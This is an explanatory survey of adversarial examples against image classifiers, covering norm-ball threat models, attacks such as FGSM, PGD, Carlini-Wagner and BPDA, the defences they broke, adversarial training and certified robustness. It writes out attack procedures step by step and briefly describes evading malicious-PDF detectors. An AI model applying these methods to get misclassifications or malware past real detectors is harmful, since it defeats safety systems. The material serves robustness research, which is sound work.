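# Adversarial examples for image classifiers and the certified defences against them

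## Images as vectors, allowed changes and three kinds of accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, within a stated limit, so that a classifier mislabels it after labelling the original correctly. With images, the change is often too small for a person to notice. Neural networks trained in the ordinary way are vulnerable to such changes, which is a concern where a wrong label can cause harm, as in driving or medical diagnosis. Researchers have proposed many defences that withstood the attacks known at the time but failed against stronger ones, a pattern that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, call a "cat-and-mouse game". Certified defences aim to end this cycle by pairing a classifier with a procedure that proves, for a given image, that no change within the limit alters the prediction.

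Such a proof is mathematical, so it needs the image written as numbers, the network written as a formula, and an exact limit on how much the image can change.

### From pixels to logits

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each holding three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for its red, green and blue brightness. Writing all these numbers down in a fixed order turns the image into a vector, or list of numbers. For example, CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) describes a file that stores each 32×32-pixel image as 3,072 bytes, with 1,024 red values, row by row, followed by 1,024 green and then 1,024 blue. Researchers usually divide every value by 255 so that the scale runs from 0 to 1 and one level of brightness becomes 1/255, or about 0.004. Each image is then a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions,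 and changing the image moves the point.

Most experiments in this field use CIFAR-10 or one of a few other datasets. MNIST contains 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each centred in a grey image of 28×28 pixels, or 784 values, according to *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digits*. ImageNet has over 15 million photographs in roughly 22,000 categories, but researchers mostly use a contest subset with 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. Its photographs vary in size, while a network needs a fixed number of inputs. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) therefore scaled and cropped the photographs and fed its network patches of 224×224 pixels, which is still a common size. With three colours, each patch has 150,528 values. TinyImageNet is a smaller version with 200 classes and images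 of 64×64 pixels, or 12,288 values.

The classifier is a function that takes this vector and returns one score per class. The simplest kind of network, which *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) uses for its survey of certified methods, alternates two operations. A linear layer multiplies its input z by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of constants b, giving Wz + b. Then a ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative entry with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The last linear layer has no ReLU after it. Its outputs are the class scores, called logits, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. Convolutional layers, the usual building block for images, are also linear layers, with matrices that consist mostly of zeros and repeated weights.

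A network small enough to work by hand has two input values, two hidden units and two classes, A and B:

- h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- logit A = h₁ + h₂ and logit B = 0.5h₁ + 2h₂ + 0.1

For the "image" x = (0.5, 0.2), the first hidden unit outputs 0.8. The second would output −0.3, but the ReLU sets it to zero. The logits are 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B, so the network predicts A. The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, which is 0.3 if A is the true class. The prediction is correct when the margin is positive, and an attacker wants to push the margin below zero.

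The gradient with respect to the input shows how to change an image to alter the network's output. It has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which some output changes as that value rises, with the weights held fixed. (Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, with the images held fixed.) In the small network the second hidden unit is off near x, so the margin there equals x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.1 and its gradient is (1, −0.5). Lowering the first value shrinks the margin twice as fast as raising the second. For a real network, the same backward pass used in training computes all 3,072 or 150,528 entries at once. Attackers often use the gradient of the loss, which training tries to reduce, instead of the gradient of the margin. The loss is usually the cross-entropy log(1 + Σ exp(logitᵢ − logit of the true class)), summed over the wrong classes, and it grows as the wrong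 logits rise relative to the right one.

### Which changes count

A threat model specifies which changes the attacker may make to an image and what the attacker knows about the classifier. Li and colleagues report that work on certified robustness mainly assumes the strongest case, a white-box attacker who knows the full architecture and every weight. This assumption does not make a proof harder, because if no image in the allowed set changes the prediction, no attacker can find one that does, however cleverly they search.

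The allowed set is nearly always a ball around the original image x, containing every image x′ whose difference from x has size at most ε, the perturbation radius. The difference δ = x′ − x is a vector with as many entries as the image has values, and a norm defines its size.

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest entry of δ, ignoring signs. A limit of 8/255 lets every value in the image move by up to 8 levels, all at the same time.
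- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It limits a total that the attacker can spend on a few pixels or spread over many.

For an image with only two values, the ℓ∞ ball is a square and the ℓ2 ball is a circle. A third norm, ℓ1, adds up the absolute values of the entries. It is less common as a threat model but appears in the formulas for ℓ∞.

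*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) defines adversarial examples using a "ground-truth" classifier, which gives roughly the label a person would and must give the original and altered images the same label. Nobody has a formula for that classifier. Restricting changes to a small norm ball avoids the need for one, on the assumption that changes this small never alter the correct label, for example from frog to ship.

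Cohen and colleagues illustrate the scale of the ℓ2 norm by noting that a change of 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 levels, ten pixels by 80 each, 100 by 25 or 1,000 by 8. A change of the same size spread evenly over all 150,528 values of an ImageNet image alters each value by about two-thirds of a level.

The same arithmetic converts between the norms. If all d values of an image change by ε, the straight-line (ℓ2) distance is √(d·ε²) = ε√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and √3,072 is about 55.4, so an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 reaches images at an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. The table converts the radii that *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses as standard tests, except the smaller of its two MNIST radii. The ImageNet row uses 8/255 only for comparison.

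| Dataset | Values per image (d) | √d | ℓ∞ radius | Farthest ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 28 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 2/255 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| TinyImageNet | 12,288 | 110.9 | 1/255 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 388 | 8/255 | 12.2 |

A proof for one norm also gives a guarantee for the other, but a weak one. A proof for every ℓ2 change up to r also covers every ℓ∞ change up to r/√d. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of about 2.3 levels on CIFAR-10 and only a third of a level on ImageNet, which is less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. In the other direction, a proof for ℓ∞ changes up to 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255, about 0.03, because an attacker allowed a larger ℓ2 change could apply all of it to one value and leave the ℓ∞ ball. This is why researchers tend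 to build separate methods for the two norms, and why a certified radius is hard to interpret without knowing the norm and the dataset.

### The linear classifier, where the answer is exact

The largest safe radius has a simple formula for a two-class linear classifier. Such a classifier computes the score w·x + b, the weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The boundary between the classes is the set of images with score zero.

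A change δ moves the score by w·δ, so everything depends on how large w·δ can get within the budget. Under an ℓ2 limit of ε, the best the attacker can do is move straight towards the boundary, along the direction of w, which shifts the score by ε‖w‖₂. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker moves every value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Each value then contributes ε|wᵢ|, and the total shift is ε‖w‖₁. The prediction can flip once the shift exceeds the score's distance from zero, so the distances to the boundary are

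- |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂ for ℓ2 changes,
- |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁ for ℓ∞ changes.

If w = (3, 4) and an image has score 0.7, the ℓ2 norm of w is 5 and the ℓ1 norm is 7, so the image's distance to the boundary is 0.7/5 = 0.14 in ℓ2 and 0.7/7 = 0.1 in ℓ∞. Lowering both pixel values by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, which puts the image exactly on the boundary. Any smaller ℓ∞ change leaves the prediction the same. With more than two classes, the same formula gives a distance for each wrong class, with w replaced by the true class's weights minus the wrong class's weights. The smallest of these distances is the safe radius.

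A ReLU network is piecewise linear. As long as no hidden unit switches on or off, it behaves like a linear classifier whose weights are the gradient with respect to the input. Petersen and Zech use this to prove that adversarial examples exist if the linear piece around an image is large enough and the true class does not change nearby. Under these conditions, a step slightly longer than the margin divided by the gradient's norm crosses the decision boundary.

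The small network from before shows why the condition about the size of the piece matters. Its margin at (0.5, 0.2) was 0.3 and its gradient was (1, −0.5), with an ℓ1 norm of 1.5, so the linear formula gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.2. But a change of 0.18 is enough to change the prediction from A to B. It takes the input to (0.32, 0.38), where the second hidden unit has switched on and the logits are 0.32 for A and 0.35 for B. The true distance is about 0.171. With two hidden units, this can be calculated by hand. With many thousands of units, any of which may switch somewhere inside the ball, the gradient at the original image proves nothing about the ball as a whole.

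### Clean, empirical robust and certified accuracy

A network is robust at a given image if the smallest margin anywhere in the ball around that image is positive. Researchers usually can't compute this minimum exactly for large networks, so they bound it from above and below.

An attack searches the ball for an image with a low margin. The lowest margin it finds is an upper bound on the true minimum. If that margin is negative, the network is not robust at the original image. If the attack finds no negative margin, an adversarial example may still exist. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) points out that attacks are heuristic and can miss adversarial examples. A verifier computes a provable lower bound on the margin across the ball. If the bound is positive, the network is robust at the original image. If it is negative, either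 an adversarial example exists or the bound is too loose to rule one out.

Counting over a test set gives three figures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly (other names are natural and standard accuracy). Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after the attacks that were tried. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly with a proof that no change within the radius alters the prediction. The figure everyone would like to have is the share of images at which the network is correct and really is robust, which Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, call true robust accuracy. Every certified image belongs to that share, and no successfully attacked image does. So for one network, one norm and one radius,

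certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy.

The last step holds because the unaltered image is inside the ball. However, certificates from randomised smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an image, have a small, stated probability of error.

The gap between the bounds depends heavily on how the network was trained. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) measured all three accuracies for networks of the same architecture. One was trained adversarially, that is, on attacked images, using an attack called PGD. Another was trained with MTL-IBP, which combines adversarial training with a loss based on provable bounds. Melis and colleagues later reported slightly higher figures for AD-CERT, a method of the same family. All figures are percentages on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ changes.

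| Training method | Radius | Clean | Empirical robust | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training (Mao and colleagues) | 2/255 | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 |
| MTL-IBP (Mao and colleagues) | 2/255 | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 |
| AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 2/255 | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 8/255 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |

For AD-CERT at 2/255, the true robust accuracy lies within a range of 3.31 percentage points. On a test set of 10,000 images, that leaves 331 that were neither broken by an attack nor proved robust. At 8/255, only 85 are undecided. For the adversarially trained network, the range is from about 0 to 72.41%. The lower bound is about 0 because the verifier certified none of the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds for each, which is not evidence that the network is fragile. Strong attacks have not broken networks of this kind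 wholesale, so the true robust accuracy is probably much nearer the top of the range, but nobody has proved it.

Certified accuracy therefore depends on both the network and the verifier. In an MNIST example from Maleki and colleagues, the more precise of two verifiers certified 22% of the images on its own. Counting an image as certified if either verifier succeeded raised the figure to 36% for the same network, against an upper bound of 48%.

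A high certified accuracy also doesn't settle which classifier is better, because raising it usually lowers clean accuracy, as the table shows. The extreme case is a classifier that labels every image "frog". No attack can change its prediction, and since a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images are frogs, its clean, empirical robust and certified accuracies are all 10% at any radius. Useful methods fall between this classifier and the undefended network, and most have settings that raise one accuracy while lowering the other. Kaulen and colleagues therefore object to the habit of reporting a single setting per method. They compare curves of the best attainable pairs of clean and certified accuracy, and by that measure recent progress looks smaller than the published single figures suggested, especially at larger radii.

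## How adversarial images are found, and how defences fell to them

When an attack finds no adversarial example, either the network is robust or the search was too weak. For many defences published since 2013, a better search did find adversarial examples, which showed that the network was not robust. Nearly all of these searches follow the gradient with respect to the image.

### The first searches

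Two groups published searches of this kind in 2013. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) studied classifiers that give malicious inputs a positive score and legitimate ones a negative score. The attacker tries to lower the score while keeping the input within a set distance of the original. Their algorithm takes a small step against the gradient of the score, moves the input back to the edge of the allowed region if the step took it outside, and repeats until the score stops falling. On MNIST, it altered a "3" until a linear classifier labelled it "7".

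Biggio and colleagues mainly tested their attack on detectors of malicious PDF files, which counted keywords in each file's structure. Adding a keyword is easy but deleting one can corrupt the file, so the attacker could only add them. Five to ten additions got almost any malicious file past a linear detector. An attacker who did not know the detector's weights did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files and attacking that. Neural networks seemed harder to evade because their score was almost flat over large regions, where the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. Adding a term that pulled the search towards known legitimate files made it evade the networks much more often. Several later defences seemed strong because of the same kind of flatness.

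Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" and found them in image classifiers. Given an image x with m values and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that produces that label:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here f(x) is the predicted label, and the second condition keeps every pixel value valid. This problem is hard to solve exactly when f is a neural network, so they replaced the condition on the label with a penalty and minimised c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), where the loss is low when the network favours label l. A larger c puts more weight on keeping the change small and less on reaching the label, so they searched for a value that balanced the two. For each value they ran L-BFGS, a general optimisation method that uses past gradients to estimate how the function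 curves.

They measured each change by its root mean square over the 784 values of an MNIST image, which is the ℓ2 norm divided by 28. One network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, classified all of its training images correctly, but changes averaging 0.058, or about 1.6 in the ℓ2 norm, reduced its accuracy on those images to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3, about five times the adversarial distortion, caused errors on only 5% of the images. Even at a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable to people, accuracy was 51%. On ImageNet photographs, an even smaller average distortion of 0.0065, less than two brightness levels out of 255, was enough to cause misclassifications by the network of Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton.

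To test whether these changes were specific to one network, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000 and trained separate networks on each. They then made adversarial versions of the test images for a network trained on the first half and tested them on other networks.

| Change to the test images | Error of a different network trained on the same half | Error of a network trained on the other half |
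|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, about 0.06 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise, 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Adversarial, enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise, 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes that fool one network transfer poorly to others, because they stop just past the first network's decision boundary. Enlarging them in the same direction makes them transfer well, which suggests that networks trained on different images are vulnerable in many of the same directions. An attacker can therefore train a substitute network, attack it and use the resulting images against a network whose weights are secret. Szegedy and colleagues also bounded how much each layer can amplify a change, and later work on Lipschitz networks developed this idea into a certified defence.

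### One step: the fast gradient sign method

L-BFGS needs many gradients for every image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the search to a single step, on the argument that networks behave almost linearly near an image. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the best ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier, a full step of ε in every value, with the gradient of the loss in place of the weights:

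x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here L is the training loss, y is the true label and ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1. The attack needs only one backward pass through the network per image.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on MNIST with ε = 0.25, a quarter of the brightness scale. A maxout network, whose hidden units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Changes of this size are easy to see, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the digits. On ImageNet, changing each value by one brightness level made the GoogLeNet network label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon.

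FGSM needs so little computation that it can run during training. Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into the training data, but generating them with L-BFGS was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised the average of two losses, one on the original image and one on its FGSM version, which they recomputed as the weights changed. The error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and the error rate on unaltered images also fell slightly. A network trained instead on images with ±0.25 added to each pixel at random still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images.

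The 17.9% came from the attack the network had trained against, so it is weak evidence of how the network would handle other attacks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) later trained CIFAR-10 networks on FGSM images. These networks correctly classified over 90% of test images attacked with FGSM, but none of those attacked in several smaller steps.

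### Many steps: projected gradient descent

That stronger attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the FGSM step and keeps the result inside the ball. Its basic form is close to the algorithm of Biggio and colleagues. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the update for the change δ as

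δ ← proj(δ + α · sign(∇ L(x + δ, y)))

where α is the step size and proj moves a change that is too large to the nearest allowed one. For the ℓ∞ norm, the attack runs as follows:

1. Pick a random starting change δ with every entry between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the changed image x + δ.
3. Move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip every entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε, and every pixel value to the range from 0 to 1.
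5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. Then start again from other random points and keep the most damaging image.

The attack increases the loss, which is the same as descending its negative, so it is called projected gradient descent. For the ℓ2 norm, each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks δ to length ε whenever it is longer.

At the image (0.5, 0.2), the two-input network introduced earlier predicts A with a margin of 0.3. The margin's gradient there is (1, −0.5), so PGD lowers the first value and raises the second. With a radius of 0.18, a step size of 0.1 and no random start, the first step reaches (0.4, 0.3), where the margin is 0.15. The second reaches (0.3, 0.4), which is outside the ball, so clipping moves it to (0.32, 0.38). The margin there is −0.03, and the network predicts B. FGSM would have reached the same point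 in one step, because the signs of this network's gradient are the same everywhere. In larger networks the signs change along the way, and PGD can change direction when they do.

More steps and more restarts make the search more thorough. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) used 200 steps from each of 10 starting points. Their ordinarily trained MNIST network misclassified 0.65% of unaltered test images, 27.72% under attack at ε = 0.1 and 99.57% at ε = 0.2. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64×64 pixels, an ordinarily trained network misclassified every image under attack at a radius of 1/255.

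### The Carlini–Wagner attack and defensive distillation

PGD looks for the worst image within a fixed radius. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the problem of finding the smallest change that produces a chosen label t. The ℓ2 version of their attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ)

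Here Zᵢ is the logit of class i. The function g is positive when some other class has a higher logit than the target t. It falls as t's logit rises relative to the highest of the others, and stops falling once t's logit is larger by κ. With κ = 0 the attack stops at the decision boundary. A larger κ produces images that the network mislabels more confidently and that transfer better to other networks. To keep pixel values valid, Carlini and Wagner wrote each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimised w instead. A binary search then finds the smallest c for which the attack succeeds.

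Carlini and Wagner used their attack to break defensive distillation, which had looked like one of the most promising defences. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues had proposed it in 2015. It divides a network's logits by a "temperature" T, such as 100, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The defender trains one network at this temperature, trains a second to reproduce the first one's probabilities at the same temperature, and then uses the second with T set back to 1. Distillation cut the success rate of the attacks known at the time from 95% to 0.5%. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 100% of the images, with or without distillation.

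The failure was numerical. A network trained at temperature 100 learns logits roughly 100 times larger than usual, to offset the division by temperature. At T = 1, a margin that would have been 5 is now 500, and the probability of the wrong class is about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻²¹⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to the probabilities of the wrong classes, so it also becomes zero, and an attack that relies on it has no direction to follow. But multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change which one is highest, so the decision boundary stays where it was. The adversarial examples were still about as close as before, and an attack that used the logits could find them.

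### Obfuscated gradients and adaptive attacks

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that many defences made gradients useless to an attacker without making the network robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three ways this can happen and how an attacker can get around each.

- Some defences include a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding pixel values. The attacker runs the real step when computing the prediction but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For rounding, which barely changes the values, the attacker can simply treat the derivative as 1. The name for this technique is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).
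- Other defences randomly resize the image or switch off parts of the network, so a single gradient reflects only one random draw. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws.
- A third group runs a long computation on the image before classifying it, such as an optimisation loop, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes on the way back. The attacker can rewrite the problem in terms of other variables, or use BPDA to skip the loop.

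They applied these techniques to nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the network, but none offered a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and the other partly. PGD adversarial training, the defence of Madry and colleagues, was one of the two that did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

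The paper also lists tests whose failure points to a problem with the search rather than to robustness. A one-step attack should not beat one with many steps, and an attacker without access to the weights should not do better than one with full access. If the radius is large enough to turn any image into any other, the attack should always succeed.

After this, researchers who proposed a defence usually tested it with an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of how that defence works. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and defeated all of them, even though most had come with such tests. No single attack would have worked against all thirteen.

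One of the thirteen was k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps up and down around every image, and the gradient at one point does not reliably show how the loss changes nearby. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the overall slope by comparing the loss at many nearby points. Attacks using this estimate reduced the accuracy of one defended network to 0.16%.

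### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Breaking defences by hand takes expert time, and results from different attacks are hard to compare. In 2020 Croce and Hein published AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) credits its popularity to these fixed settings, the variety of the attacks and automatic checks that the search has converged. The four attacks are:

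- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, a form of PGD that reduces its step size when progress stalls.
- Auto-PGD aimed at specific wrong labels. Its loss is a difference of logits divided by the spread among the highest ones, so multiplying all the logits by 100, as distillation in effect does, makes no difference.
- Fast Adaptive Boundary, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
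- Square Attack, which changes randomly placed square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients, so it can succeed where they are misleading.

An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail. AutoAttack is the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of defended networks, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). The April 2026 RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 lists 98 defended networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. It gives each network's accuracy under AutoAttack and, where another attack reduced accuracy further, the lower figure as well. A few of its entries are below, in per cent.

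| Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 18.50 | 7.40 |
| PGD adversarial training (Madry and colleagues) | 87.14 | 44.04 | 44.04 |
| Stable neural ODE | 93.73 | 71.28 | 64.20 |
| MeanSparse | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| Adversarial training at large scale (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |

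Jacobian regularisation, another defence published at ICLR, trains the network's gradients to resemble natural images. AutoAttack reduces its accuracy almost to zero. The stable neural ODE replaces part of an adversarially trained network with a system of differential equations. Adversarial images made against the original network and transferred to the modified one reduced its accuracy to about seven percentage points below what AutoAttack had measured.

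MeanSparse, a more recent defence, suppresses small variations in the internal features of a trained network. Applied to the network by Bartoldson and colleagues, it seemed to raise accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. But suppressing small variations also flattens the gradient, and Auto-PGD combined with BPDA brought accuracy down to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's 73.71%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of robust networks with ordinary ones, still describes MeanSparse as the most robust entry, at 75.28%.

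AutoAttack takes a lot of computing time, so some researchers run only part of it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), for example, used three attacks with 40 steps instead of the default 100, on a quarter of the test images. On the same images, a weaker search can only leave the reported accuracy unchanged or raise it.

### Adversarial training, the defence that lasted

Adversarial training in the form that Madry and colleagues gave it has held up far better than the other defences of its time. It treats robustness as a contest between the weights θ and the change δ:

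min over θ of the average, over training images (x, y), of [ max over allowed δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the loss on the worst allowed version of each image, and the outer minimisation finds weights that make this loss small on average. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images, holds the resulting changes fixed and updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. If PGD found the exact maximum, Danskin's theorem in optimisation would justify holding the changes fixed, because the gradient at the worst image would also be a gradient of the worst-case loss. PGD only approximates the maximum, so training lowers an estimate that may be below the true worst-case loss.

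Madry and colleagues reported about 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their own 20-step attack. Years of work on stronger attacks have lowered the figure for that network only to 44.04%. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* recounts how the best accuracy on the RobustBench ranking then rose to 71% over six years. The leading networks were often very large ones from industrial laboratories.

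Much of the later improvement came from data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and researchers now add millions of artificial ones from diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The top RobustBench entry, by Bartoldson and colleagues, used 300 million artificial images. Its loss function, a widely used variant called TRADES, adds the ordinary loss on the original image to a penalty for predicting differently on the attacked one. The weight on the penalty sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

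*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported a higher figure, 74.97% under AutoAttack with 95.76% clean accuracy. RobustBench did not list it as of April 2026. Earlier leaders were mostly WideResNets, a family of wide convolutional networks, but Wu and colleagues used a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and learns which ones to relate to each other. In one of their experiments, a smaller transformer trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 56.85% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack and 77.16% on clean images. Training the same network on a mix with nine artificial images in ten raised these figures to 73.77% and 94.40%.

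Robust networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. Bunzel compared networks on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, and those in the CIFAR-10 ranking at 8/255 were on average 7.6 points less accurate. The average gap was 12 points against the best ordinary network of any architecture, which reaches 99.5%. About half of the architecture matches are approximate, but the average gap was still 7.9 points when Bunzel kept only the exact ones.

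Bartoldson and colleagues also asked how far adversarial training can go. They trained hundreds of networks and fitted formulas for the loss, such as

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and the other letters are constants to fit. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. B and E also depend on the quality of the artificial images. Even with perfect images, the formulas predict that accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which the researchers estimate would keep 25,000 of the best chips of 2024 busy for roughly 3,000 years. This extrapolates far beyond any network they trained and assumes today's training methods.

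One reason for the ceiling may be that some attacked images no longer clearly show their original class. In a small study, three volunteers from the team and the AI model GPT-4 tried to label the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, on which AutoAttack had fooled the team's best network. By the study's criteria, 727 of these no longer showed the original class clearly, and some clearly showed a different one. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, average human accuracy is 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

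Three people from one research team are a small sample, and the images they labelled were built to fool a network rather than people. Still, the result casts doubt on the assumption that no change inside the norm ball alters the correct label. At 8/255 this seems false for about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test images, so a perfect score would not be a sensible goal. Without the 727 invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49% instead of 73.71%.

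### An error that PGD missed

All of these robust accuracies are only upper bounds. Gowal and colleagues give an example in which PGD missed an adversarial image that an exhaustive method found. They took an MNIST "eight" and a medium-sized network that they had trained to be easy to verify, and ran PGD with a radius of 0.1, again using 200 steps from each of 10 random starts. The network still labelled the worst image from these 2,000 steps "eight".

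They then gave the same problem to a complete verifier, which works through the possible combinations of on and off hidden units, ruling out whole groups at a time. Inside the same ball, it found an image that the network labels "two".

Gowal and colleagues plotted the loss around the original image and found two reasons why PGD had missed the adversarial images. First, these images lay in a corner of the ball. PGD moves by steps of a set size and then clips, so unless the steps become very small, it can bounce between the edges without landing in the corner. Second, over a large part of the ball, the gradient pointed towards a different region, where the loss was high but the label was still correct. The network was an ordinary small convolutional network, with no rounding, randomness or other trick to obscure its gradients.

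Such misses seem to be rare for networks trained in this way. For the best MNIST network that Gowal and colleagues trained with their method, PGD found errors on 2.11% of the test images at a radius of 0.1. The verifier proved that the true figure is at most 2.23%, so PGD missed at most 12 of the 10,000 images. For their adversarially trained network, PGD found errors on only 1.34% of the images, but the verifier could not prove a useful bound within 10 minutes per image, so the number of errors that PGD missed is unknown.

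## Why small changes fool image classifiers

An ordinarily trained network labels most photographs correctly, even with random noise added, yet almost every photograph has an adversarial example close by. Researchers have attributed this to the linearity of networks, the geometry of high-dimensional space, fragile patterns in the images, a shortage of training data and, most recently, the way networks represent many features with few units. These explanations differ on whether a defence is possible and what trade-offs it would involve.

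### Many small effects add up

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the way a linear unit sums its inputs. A unit with n inputs computes w·x. As with the linear classifier described earlier, a change of ε in every input that follows the signs of the weights raises this sum by

ε‖w‖₁ = εmn

where m is the average size of a weight. The ℓ∞ size of the change is ε however many inputs there are, but its effect grows in proportion to n.

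Random signs have a much smaller effect because most of the increases and decreases cancel. The average effect is zero, and its typical size is ε‖w‖₂, which equals εm√n if all the weights have the same size m. The aligned change is then √n times as strong, a factor of about 388 for a 224×224 colour image. With weights of size 0.01 and a change of one brightness level, the aligned change moves the unit's output by 5.9 and the random one by about 0.015. The factor is smaller if the weights vary in size, about 310 for normally distributed weights.

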